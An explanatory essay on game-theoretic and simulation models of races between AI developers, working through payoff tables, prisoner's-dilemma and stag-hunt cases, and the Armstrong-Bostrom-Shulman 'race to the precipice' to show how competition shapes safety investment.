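# Race models in AI forecasting: how game theory and evolutionary simulation explain safety investment, and what a scenario can take from them

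## What race models add to compute and growth models

A race model is a small mathematical game in which rival AI developers gain by finishing first and can go faster by taking less care. Economists and AI safety researchers use these games to study how much developers would spend on safety, and how that changes when a competitor speeds up or holds back. Forecasters also use two larger kinds of model. They use compute-centric takeoff models to project AI progress from computing power, research effort and the automation of research, and economic growth models to weigh the wealth AI could bring against the chance that it ends in catastrophe. Both kinds usually leave out competition, so the modeler either sets a developer's safety spending directly or has a single decision-maker choose it.

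Forecasters often turn such models into a scenario, a story of how AI development could go, with dates and often with numbers and branching endings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published a well-known one, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It follows a fictional leading company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind, and it has both a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. In 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) from 2030 to 2040.

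### From chips to capability

To put dates in such a story, a writer needs some model of how fast AI improves. Many of these models start from compute: the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer runs. Developers spend compute on research, and the research yields better algorithms. Better algorithms and more chips together make more capable AI, which then does more of the research. One version of this loop, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), fits on a line. (METR is an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.)

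dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, roughly how much capability a developer gets out of each chip. L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra people and extra compute help, and β determines how much harder improvements become as software gets better.

The loop works through f, the share of tasks AI can do. As C × S grows, f rises and people move to the tasks that remain. When AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people; at 99 percent, a hundred times as many. People working in parallel get in each other's way, so research speeds up by much less. With α at 0.25, which is inside METR's range, a hundredfold increase in people per task makes research about 3.2 times as fast, before counting any growth in compute. With METR's educated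 guesses for all the parameters, the middle forecast puts 99 percent automation in 2032.

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2040, uses the same loop with many more parts in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). METR counted 33 parameters in that model and 8 in METR's own. Progress in the AI Futures Model goes through three stages. AI first automates coding, which ends with an "Automated Coder" able to replace a project's whole coding staff. It then automates research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Finally, AI improves itself without needing human researchers. The takeoff period runs from the Automated Coder to an AI that beats top human experts in every field.

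These equations do not explain why a company divides its compute as it does. In METR's version, compute and human labour are inputs, and METR assumes, for example, that compute grows 2.6 times a year until 2029. The AI Futures Model assigns fixed percentages of compute to training, experiments and automated coders. Safety research gets its share the same way. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, projects how a leading company would use its chips. The share for customers falls from 33 percent in 2024 to 13 percent in late 2027, while the share for internal research work grows from 25 to 63 percent. Alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, falls from 5 to 3 percent of that internal work, but its share of the company's total compute rises from a little over 1 percent to just under 2 percent. Dean describes this part of the forecast as a best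 guess. The heading of the late 2027 column includes the word "racing", but the calculation does not include a rival company.

Policy proposals work the same way. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that regulators require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for openly published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability. The group entered these shares in its model to estimate how much more slowly capability would grow. This is a good way to find out what a rule would do if companies obeyed it, but it can't show what they would choose without the rule or how hard they would try to get around it.

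*GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy hosted by the research group Epoch AI, is a partial exception. It simulates how compute is split between training new models and running finished ones, but safety research falls into neither category.

METR expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. The AI Futures Project now assumes in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Whether a developer would deliberately slow down depends partly on its competitors, but these forecasting models take that decision as given.

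### One planner, no race

Economists have asked how much danger AI progress is worth. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks under what conditions society should continue rapid AI progress or stop it. The decision-maker in this kind of work is a social planner, an imaginary ruler who picks what is best for everyone.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. Under log utility, a common assumption in economics, a 10 percent gain is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. But rich people have more to lose by dying, so the planner may run AI for some years and then stop.

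How much extinction risk to accept for faster growth depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner with a coefficient above one accepts very little extinction risk, however much AI would speed up growth. Log utility, where the coefficient equals one, is the boundary case.

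Much of this literature assumes that stagnation is safe, an assumption Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) drop in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If a dangerous technology already exists, growth can lower the risk, because it brings protective inventions sooner and because a richer planner will spend more on safety. In their model, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high. This gives a reason for safety spending, which the takeoff models lack, but the reason is wealth, and a developer worried about a competitor has other concerns.

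A single planner has no rivals to race. It gets all the benefits of speed and bears all the danger, so it speeds up only when the total gain is worth the total risk. An impatient or optimistic planner might still accept great danger, but fear that someone else will get there first never makes it accept danger it would rather avoid. A commenter in a 2019 forum thread, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, raised this objection early on, arguing that fear of falling behind can drive spending on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich a society becomes.

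AI executives describe pausing as a decision that depends on what their competitors do, which a model with one decision-maker cannot represent. When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins from this exchange.

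### Two labs and a shared danger

Game theory provides the missing vocabulary, which a made-up example with two AI labs can introduce. Labs A and B are both a year away from a breakthrough worth 100 to whichever lab makes it first. Each lab must choose a strategy, or plan of action, which here means working carefully or working fast. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of winning. If only one works fast, the fast lab wins 80 percent of the time.

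The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. In this example, a fast lab adds 1 percent a month to it and a careful lab adds nothing. Over a year, the chance of catastrophe is 11 percent with one fast lab and 21 percent with two. The first figure is 1 − e^(−0.12), slightly less than 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen only once. A catastrophe destroys the prize for both labs.

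A lab's payoff is its expected winnings given both labs' strategies. If A is fast and B is careful, A wins 80 percent of the time and the prize survives 89 percent of the time, so if the prize is worth 100, A's payoff is about 71.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | A 50, B 50 | A 18, B 71 |
| A fast | A 71, B 18 | A 39, B 39 |

A does better by being fast whether B is careful (71 against 50) or fast (39 against 18). The same is true for B, so both labs race. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own. Both labs would be better off if both were careful, but neither can bring that about alone.

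Two separate forces keep them racing. One is the hazard externality, the danger that a developer's speed creates for others and that the developer therefore ignores. When both labs are fast, A's speed lowers the prize's chance of surviving from 89 to 79 percent. That destroys about 10 points of value, split equally between A and B, and A counts only its own 5. With three equal labs, each would count a third of the damage it does.

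The other force is the contest for the prize, which is much stronger with these numbers. If A slowed down alone, it would gain 5 points from the lower danger but lose about 27 because its chance of winning would fall from 50 to 20 percent. A would keep racing even if it cared about B's 5-point gain as much as its own.

This result depends on the numbers. If each fast lab adds 5 percent a month to the danger instead of 1, a lab does better to be careful when its rival is careful (a payoff of 50 rather than 44), but it still does better to race when its rival races (15 rather than 11). So even with five times the danger, there are two Nash equilibria, one where both labs are careful and one where both race, and which one happens depends on what the labs expect of each other.

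### From patents to catastrophe

Economists studied races long before anyone applied them to AI. Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) modeled how market structure affects the speed of research, with each firm deciding once how much to invest. Harris and Vickers (1987) let firms respond to each other's progress, so that a firm could overtake its rival or become discouraged after falling behind. The worst outcome for the loser of a patent race is wasted money. AI race models add a disaster that harms everyone, including the winner. Later work builds on the "race to the precipice" of Armstrong and colleagues (2016), an early example in which teams trade safety for speed in one simultaneous choice. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) identify the common hazard as what separates their model from the patent literature. Because of this hazard, an AI lab in these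 games benefits when its rival is careful, not only when it is slow, and sometimes has a reason to hold back so that the rival will too.

### Takeoff and growth models that do contain rivals

A few recent models put competitors inside the larger machinery. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, places three labs in a compute-based model of the takeoff period. The capability of a lab's best model, F, grows according to

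dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

where K is the lab's compute, φ(F) is how much a model of that capability speeds up research, and ε reflects diminishing returns. This is the familiar loop with one addition, the x, which is the share of compute that the lab puts into capability research. Each lab picks its own x, knowing that the others are picking theirs and that a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them.

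In Gan's calibration, three racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months. Under a common speed limit that binds every lab, they would take 69 months. Gan presents these numbers as illustrative, and the 18 months is an input taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research, infers how strong the contest for the prize would have to be to make them do that, and uses the result to estimate how they would behave under different rules. Safety's share of compute is fixed at 5 percent throughout, so even in this model no lab chooses how much compute to give to safety.

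*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026, draft) replaces the planner in a growth model with competing teams, which may invest less in safety than a planner would. If racing also makes the teams richer, they eventually stop racing once they are rich enough, though often later than would be best. A team with a big enough lead can sometimes invest as much in safety as a planner would and still win.

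### What a scenario writer needs to know

AI 2027 originally had one ending, and a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises was added later. Choosing branches that way is reasonable in a story meant to get people thinking, but someone who wants to know which branch is more likely needs reasons for the companies' decisions.

The scenario writer's most basic decision is how much compute OpenBrain gives to safety, and whether that amount would rise if its lead grew from three months to nine. The writer also has to decide who slows down first, perhaps the leader, which has time to spare, or a follower that has given up on winning. A rival that sees OpenBrain pause might pause too, or might use the time to overtake it. All of these choices could change if OpenBrain learned that a competitor was closer than it had thought, or couldn't tell whether a competitor had really stopped.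 Race models give different answers to these questions, in large part because they differ on whether a careful rival makes a lab want to be careful too.

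## Deciding which game the developers are playing

Most of a race model's conclusions follow from its author's assumptions about who the players are, what they can do, who suffers in a disaster, where the race ends and what developers give up for safety. Two modelers can therefore disagree about whether developers will race without either making a mathematical mistake. *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, a 2018 essay, argued that the gains and harms two AI powers expect determine which game they are in.

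### Players, moves and finish lines

The players in Fudenberg and Koh's model are two firms that maximize profit. In a disaster, a firm loses only its future profits, and the two economists note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), the players are governments. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks that matter to the economy or the military. Abraham and colleagues assume that each government steers its country's companies and can always speed them up by diverting resources from reducing risk.

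Treating a government as a single decision-maker is a big simplification. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also makes it and lists it among its model's limits. A US administration that wants to win the next election, for example, may choose a policy that is bad for the country in the long run.

The models also differ in the moves they allow. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can choose any speed, including a full stop, and change it at any moment. Roussel and colleagues allow only racing and pausing, because they think governments decide in coarse steps. The meaning of "restraint" varies as well. A restrained country in the RAND report still builds AGI, only more carefully, while in other models it builds nothing.

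In most of these games, a disaster hits everyone. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player who takes unsafe steps builds up a risk that only that player bears. In a single round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe earn an average of 59 each, while two who are always unsafe earn an average of 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. The unsafe pair therefore earns less than the safe pair once the accumulated risk passes about 13 percent. Private risk gives a player its own reason to be careful, whereas a player facing a shared disaster counts only its own part of the damage.

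Race models also differ on whether there is a finish line. Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI is certain to arrive and that exactly one country will develop it. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line; each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), call "race" a misnomer, because two parties normally race for something only one can have. An article in Lawfare points out that a leader could bring a laggard level at almost no cost by giving it a copy of the model. Some analysts expect laggards to catch up through espionage. Developers have less reason to race when coming second is nearly as good as coming first.

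### Does safety slow a developer down?

Race models usually assume that safety work slows developers down, an effect known in the field as the alignment tax. The objection is that work meant to make AI safe often makes it more useful too. Training on human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop, gave companies chatbots that follow instructions, and businesses prefer to buy such systems. Carelessness can also cause delays. Abraham and colleagues concede that fast development might cause small accidents, and that a public backlash could then stall AI development.

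In their model, x is the chance that a careful country reaches AGI first when its rival accelerates, and they keep x below one half. If x were above one half, care would make a country more likely to win, and accelerating would be a mistake whatever the rival did. They think x is unlikely to be that high.

The reply is that developers already do the safety work that pays for itself, such as stopping a chatbot from insulting customers. Race models are about the safety work beyond that, such as holding back a finished system for three more months of testing, or moving compute to safety research that no customer will notice. This work takes time, which a rival can use to get ahead. The reply is the better argument for modeling purposes, because safety can help sales overall even if the last and most demanding part of it slows a developer down.

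There is little direct evidence on the size of the tax. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) points to OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI safe, after both of the team's leaders resigned. OpenAI may have seen the team as a burden, but companies also close teams for other reasons.

### The game in a two-by-two table

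*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, makes its argument with a very simple game in which two sides each choose to race to superintelligence or to pause. If both pause, both get 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. A winner that keeps control of its AI gets W and the loser gets −W, because one side's gain is the other's loss. With probability q, the winner loses control of its AI and both sides get −D, for doom.

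A side that races alone is sure to finish first. It gets W with probability 1 − q and −D with probability q, while the side that paused gets −W or −D with the same probabilities. If both race, winning and losing average out to zero and each side is left with −qD. One side's payoffs are therefore:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| **Race** | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

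If the rival races, racing beats pausing by (1 − q)W, which is above zero unless doom is certain. The term −qD is in both cells of that column, so it drops out of the comparison. If the rival pauses, racing is better only when

(1 − q)W − qD > 0, which rearranges to q < W / (W + D).

When q is below that line, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, yet both sides would prefer 0 to −qD. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When q is above the line, a side does best to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. This is a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, and who each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others.

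If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the line is at 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. With W at 10 and D at 90, the payoffs on either side of it are:

| One side's payoff | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It races, rival pauses | 5 | −10 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| It pauses, rival races | −14 | −26 |

At 5 percent, a side that expects its rival to pause can gain 5 by racing. At 20 percent it would lose 10, so neither side wants to break a mutual pause.

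A stag hunt can still end in a race, because pausing alone is the worst outcome at 20 percent as well. Pausing is the better choice only if a side thinks the probability that its rival will pause is above (1 − q)W / qD. With these numbers, that threshold is 44 percent when q is 20 percent and 81 percent when q is 12 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as q falls toward the line. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact needs enforceable brakes rather than trust, since restraint makes sense only for a side that is confident the other is constrained too.

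The line between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose. Losing matters only if the rival races, and in that case racing is already the better choice. So fear of Chinese or American domination can't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does mean each side must be more confident that the other will pause before pausing itself.

If losing is much less bad than winning is good, a third game, called deadlock, appears at very low q. Both sides then prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause, so there is no dilemma to solve. Some analysts see benefits in speed itself. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, includes an essay by Kreps on how accelerating could make relations between rivals more stable.

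The payoff of 0 for mutual restraint is also questionable. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Suppose a pause freezes the current order, which is worth 5 to the leader and −5 to the follower. With W at 10 and D at 90, the leader prefers a mutual pause once q passes 5 percent, but the follower only once q passes 15 percent. If q is between 5 and 15 percent, the follower would break a deal that the leader wanted to keep.

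### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

The argument that developers face a prisoner's dilemma starts from how much the winner stands to gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country a few months behind on AGI might stay behind permanently, which would make any arms control agreement unstable. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments whom the forum post quotes at length, adds that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but people who fear AGI see building it as equivalent to firing it. A country that stayed out of the race could not retaliate once its rival had a working system. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

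In the two-by-two game, the line reaches 50 percent only if doom is no worse than winning is good. It would be strange for a government to think this about human extinction. It is more plausible for a firm that counts only its own profits, since a disaster costs it roughly what it would otherwise have earned. One commenter on the post also noted that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may put an enormous value on winning. Which game the players are in can therefore depend on whether they are firms or states, as well as on q.

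The RAND report, despite its title, contains both games. Being first to AGI is worth A, being second is worth B, and both countries pay a shared cost c if either one accelerates. If the rival is careful, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt when c is larger. Suppose first place is worth 100, second place 20, and a careful country has a 20 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. Then accelerating gains a country 24, and the answer depends on whether c is more or less than 24. If the rival has already accelerated, both countries will pay c anyway, so it drops out just as doom does in the two-by-two game.

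RAND's assumption that exactly one country will develop AGI matters a lot. In its game, two careful countries still compete for one prize, and each has an even chance of coming second. In the forum post's game, a mutual pause ends the race and nobody loses. RAND's line therefore depends on how bad it is to be second. If second place were worth 0 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating would rise from 24 to 30, and the prisoner's dilemma would cover more cases. RAND's line suits a scenario writer who believes that somebody will certainly build AGI, and the forum post's suits one who thinks a halt is possible.

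*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper by Root (2026), models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the one-shot game, cooperation would bring the highest growth, but each country's best choice is sabotage. Root finds that powerful new weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes make this worse, but that existential risks that build up over time can create conditions for cooperation.

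*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) offers a psychological reason why developers might race even if the true danger is high. Decision-makers see the loss of their position as certain and immediate, and catastrophe as a distant possibility, so they act to avoid the loss. In the two-by-two game, this means they use too low a value for q or D, and that error puts them in a prisoner's dilemma.

The forum post, by contrast, argues that the people in charge already hold risk estimates that make the game a stag hunt. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probability at which the game becomes a stag hunt depends on how bad a leader thinks catastrophe is compared with winning, and nobody has asked them that. For a treaty, a government's view would matter, not a developer's. Roussel and colleagues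 use similar material, mainly expert statements, opinion polls and new government institutes, to argue that states increasingly fear losing control of AI. But polls measure public worry rather than what a government would give up.

Martin and Kelly make the strongest claim for restraint in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (November 2026, in the law and security forum Just Security). They argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the two-by-two game, this is true above the line if each state has enough confidence in the other. Below the line, a mutual pause is better for the pair, but each state would rather break it.

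*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American sprint could provoke the race it is meant to win. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) made a similar argument and objected to treating the rival's choice as fixed. If this is right about China, cooperation in a stag hunt is much easier to reach than the usual talk of an arms race implies, because America would be the first to destroy the confidence that both sides will hold back.

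### Tan's suicide region

Tan reaches the bleakest conclusion in this debate by asking a different question. Two countries are already close to AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy first or let the other do so. The system is worth V, it is safe with probability π, and deploying it costs I. If it is unsafe, each country loses D. The country that deploys second gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are:

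Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in the payoffs for both leading and following, so it cancels when a country compares the two. The size of the catastrophe therefore has no effect on the choice.

In a winner-takes-all race with S = 0, V = 50, π = 80 percent, I = 10 and D = 200, the leader expects 40 − 40 − 10 = −10 and the follower expects −40. Each country would rather lose 10 than 40, so each hurries to deploy a system that it expects to make it worse off. Tan calls the range of V in which this happens the suicide region. Here it runs from 12.5, above which leading is better than following, to 62.5, above which the leader expects a net gain. A worse catastrophe widens the region. If D doubles to 400, the lower end stays at 12.5 and the upper end rises to 112.5.

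So a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would not slow the race by convincing everyone that D is large. Tan instead considers two changes to the payoffs. The first is a deposit that the leader forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The deposit has to be twice D to align private decisions with what is best for both countries. Tan admits that nobody could post that much for a truly existential risk, though a smaller deposit would still help. The second is sharing the prize, and in the example the follower would need about 44 percent of the value.

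### Whether one side's restraint lowers the risk

The two-by-two game and Tan's game agree about what happens when a rival is going ahead, which is the right-hand column of the two-by-two table. In both, the danger is the same whichever side gets there first, so shared ruin doesn't affect the choice. The two-by-two game also has a left-hand column, in which the rival pauses and one side's restraint cuts the chance of doom from q to zero. Tan's game has no such column. If one country waits, the other deploys at once with the same chance of disaster, and Tan states that waiting "has no impact on the likelihood of global catastrophe". Tan attributes the difference from the RAND report to timing, since Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins and Tan models a race already under way.

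So the stag hunt depends on a pause by one side being able to lower the risk, at least when the other side pauses too. It is worth asking what would happen if restraint also helped when the rival kept racing. Suppose that a side's pause then lowers the chance of doom from q to a smaller figure, r. Pausing beats racing if

(q − r)D > (1 − r)W.

When W is 10, D is 90 and q is 20 percent, r has to be below 10 percent. If one side's restraint more than halves the danger, each side should pause whatever the other does, and the race ends without either having to trust the other.

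Tan's own formula allows for this. If the two countries' systems have different chances of being safe, the gain from leading (with S at 0) becomes

πV − I + D(π − π_rival)

and D is back in the decision. Tan uses this to show that a country which thinks its rival careless has an extra reason to race, a "saviour premium" that grows with the size of the catastrophe. The same term becomes a penalty if the rival's system would be the safer one, for example because the rival, no longer under pressure, takes time to test it. In the example above, if waiting let the rival reach 95 percent safety, leading and following would both be worth −10, and any larger D would favour waiting. Tan accepts that a leader who could verify that its rival was far behind would have time for safety, which is exactly the case in which dropping back lowers the danger.

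The model of Roussel and colleagues includes this effect. A racing state's AI brings catastrophe 15 percent of the time, but a pausing state can still win, and its AI is then safe. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give a race when the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the result is a stag hunt, which they call the Trust world. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races, because pausing still leaves it an 18 percent chance of winning safely. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of equal contests, there is also a range, from roughly 1.4 to 3.6, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The 15 percent is a rough figure drawn from surveys of AI researchers, so the boundaries matter less than their order.

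Which assumption fits depends on how an AI catastrophe would happen. If only the winner's system is dangerous and both sides build equally dangerous ones, a side that drops out does not reduce the risk while its rival continues. If a loser's system can also cause a catastrophe, as one commenter on the forum post suggested, every side that stops removes a source of danger. This was true of Labs A and B. When both were fast, one of them slowing down cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 21 to 11 percent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from whichever firm is ahead. A follower that slows down does not change the risk, and a leader that slows down lowers it only until its rival overtakes it.

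## Solving a one-shot race: the race to the precipice

In most of the games described so far, a developer either races or holds back. But safety spending can be any size, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose how much care to take. The model is small enough to solve by hand, and unlike the two-by-two games, it includes how much the teams know about each other.

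### Capability, safety and enmity

Suppose n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner switches on an AI, so the losers' safety levels don't affect the danger.

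Going from no precautions to total safety lowers a team's score by one point, however capable the team is. So µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is 0.1, the teams are almost equally capable and the most careless one wins. When µ is 10, two teams differ in capability by more than three points on average, and the weaker one usually can't catch up even by dropping every precaution.

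A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds one. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

On this scale, a low value of e represents a disaster far worse than losing. Enmity is the difference between winning and losing, divided by the difference between winning and disaster. In the earlier example, where winning was worth 10, losing −10 and doom −90, those differences are 20 and 100, so e is 0.2. A government that fears extinction much more than it fears losing to its rival has low enmity, even if it hates the rival.

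### When no team knows any capability

Armstrong and colleagues solve the race under three assumptions about what the teams know. In the version where teams know least, a team doesn't know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew how much money and talent they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work.

All the teams are then in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Its own win is worth s on average and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so taking a rival's place gains it s × e. The whole gain is therefore ε × s × e/µ. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. That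 costs ε/n. If the gain is larger, every team keeps cutting, and if the cost is larger, every team adds precautions. They stop where the two are equal:

s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, it gives 1, so there is no danger. With five teams it gives 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Reducing safety by a given amount raises a team's chance of winning equally however many rivals it has. But a team with four rivals wins only a fifth of the time, so its carelessness is less likely to hurt it.

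### When each team knows its own capability

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. With two teams and e = 1, it is an equilibrium for each team to set its safety at half its capability. To check this, suppose the rival follows that rule, which leaves the other half of its capability as its score. A team that chooses safety s has a score of x − s, so it beats any rival whose capability is below 2(x − s). The chance of that is 2(x − s)/µ. The team's payoff is this chance multiplied by s, and the product is largest when s = x/2, so the team's best reply is to follow the same rule.

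A bidder in a sealed-bid auction solves the same problem. Someone who values a painting at x keeps the difference between x and the bid, and a higher bid wins more often but leaves less to keep. Safety is what a winning team keeps. The general formula is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, and weak teams take big risks because they can't win any other way.

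### When every team knows every capability

If all capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Call it Δ. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety below the leader's safety minus Δ, so the most it can get by winning is s_top − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e) × s_top. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the second team to overtake, and that point is where the two amounts are equal:

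s_top = Δ/e

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, with µ = 2 and e = 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, both choose total safety and there is no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team sets its safety at 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. If both know both capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the gap between them. Here the gap is 0.3, so the leader sets its safety at 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. If the weaker team's capability were 0.3 instead of 1.2, the gap would be wide enough for the leader to choose total safety, whereas with private knowledge the chance of disaster would still be 25 percent.

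### What raises and lowers the danger

Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities the teams might have. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
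| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Halving enmity greatly reduces the danger. The largest drop is for five teams that know nothing, from 60 to 20 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects, and a merger also reduces the number of teams. A higher µ always makes the race safer, but they say little can be done to raise it beyond steering research toward approaches where skimping on safety gains little.

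The danger is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's parameters. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with private knowledge and 9.7 percent with public knowledge. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take risks, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the winner is dangerous whenever the second team is close behind, which happens much more often.

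The last row of the table shows the exception. When µ and enmity are both low, every team is weak. Under private knowledge, weak teams take risks even if they hardly mind losing, because the rival that would beat them is about as careless. Under public knowledge, when enmity is low, a small lead is enough for the leader to take no risks.

More teams usually mean more danger, but if capabilities are private and µ is high, adding teams lowers the danger because the winner is less likely to be weak. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. This exception matters little in practice because it appears only when the danger is already low, around 5 percent or less for e = 0.5.

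The effect of the number of competitors also depends on whose carelessness determines the danger. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that every competitor ends up with a system and that the most reckless one sets the danger for all. In this model, if the players value winning less than they fear catastrophe, recklessness is highest with two competitors and falls as more join, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest among many. Neither model requires teams to fund capability from a budget.

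### A cliff in the payoffs

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information increases the danger. In the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), they made their advice conditional on the results holding in more realistic models.

One unrealistic feature is that the highest score wins for certain. In *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, this creates a "cliff" that drives the race to the bottom. The post includes a general rule for two players: a developer should move resources from safety to capability only if

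(percentage fall in its chance of a safe AI) / (percentage rise in its chance of winning) < (share of the value it expects to lose if the rival wins instead)

Suppose a small cut lowers a developer's chance of a safe AI from 80 to 79.2 percent, a fall of 1 percent, and raises its chance of winning from 50 to 51 percent, a rise of 2 percent. The left side is then one half, so the cut is worth making only if the developer expects a rival's win to be worth less than about half as much as its own.

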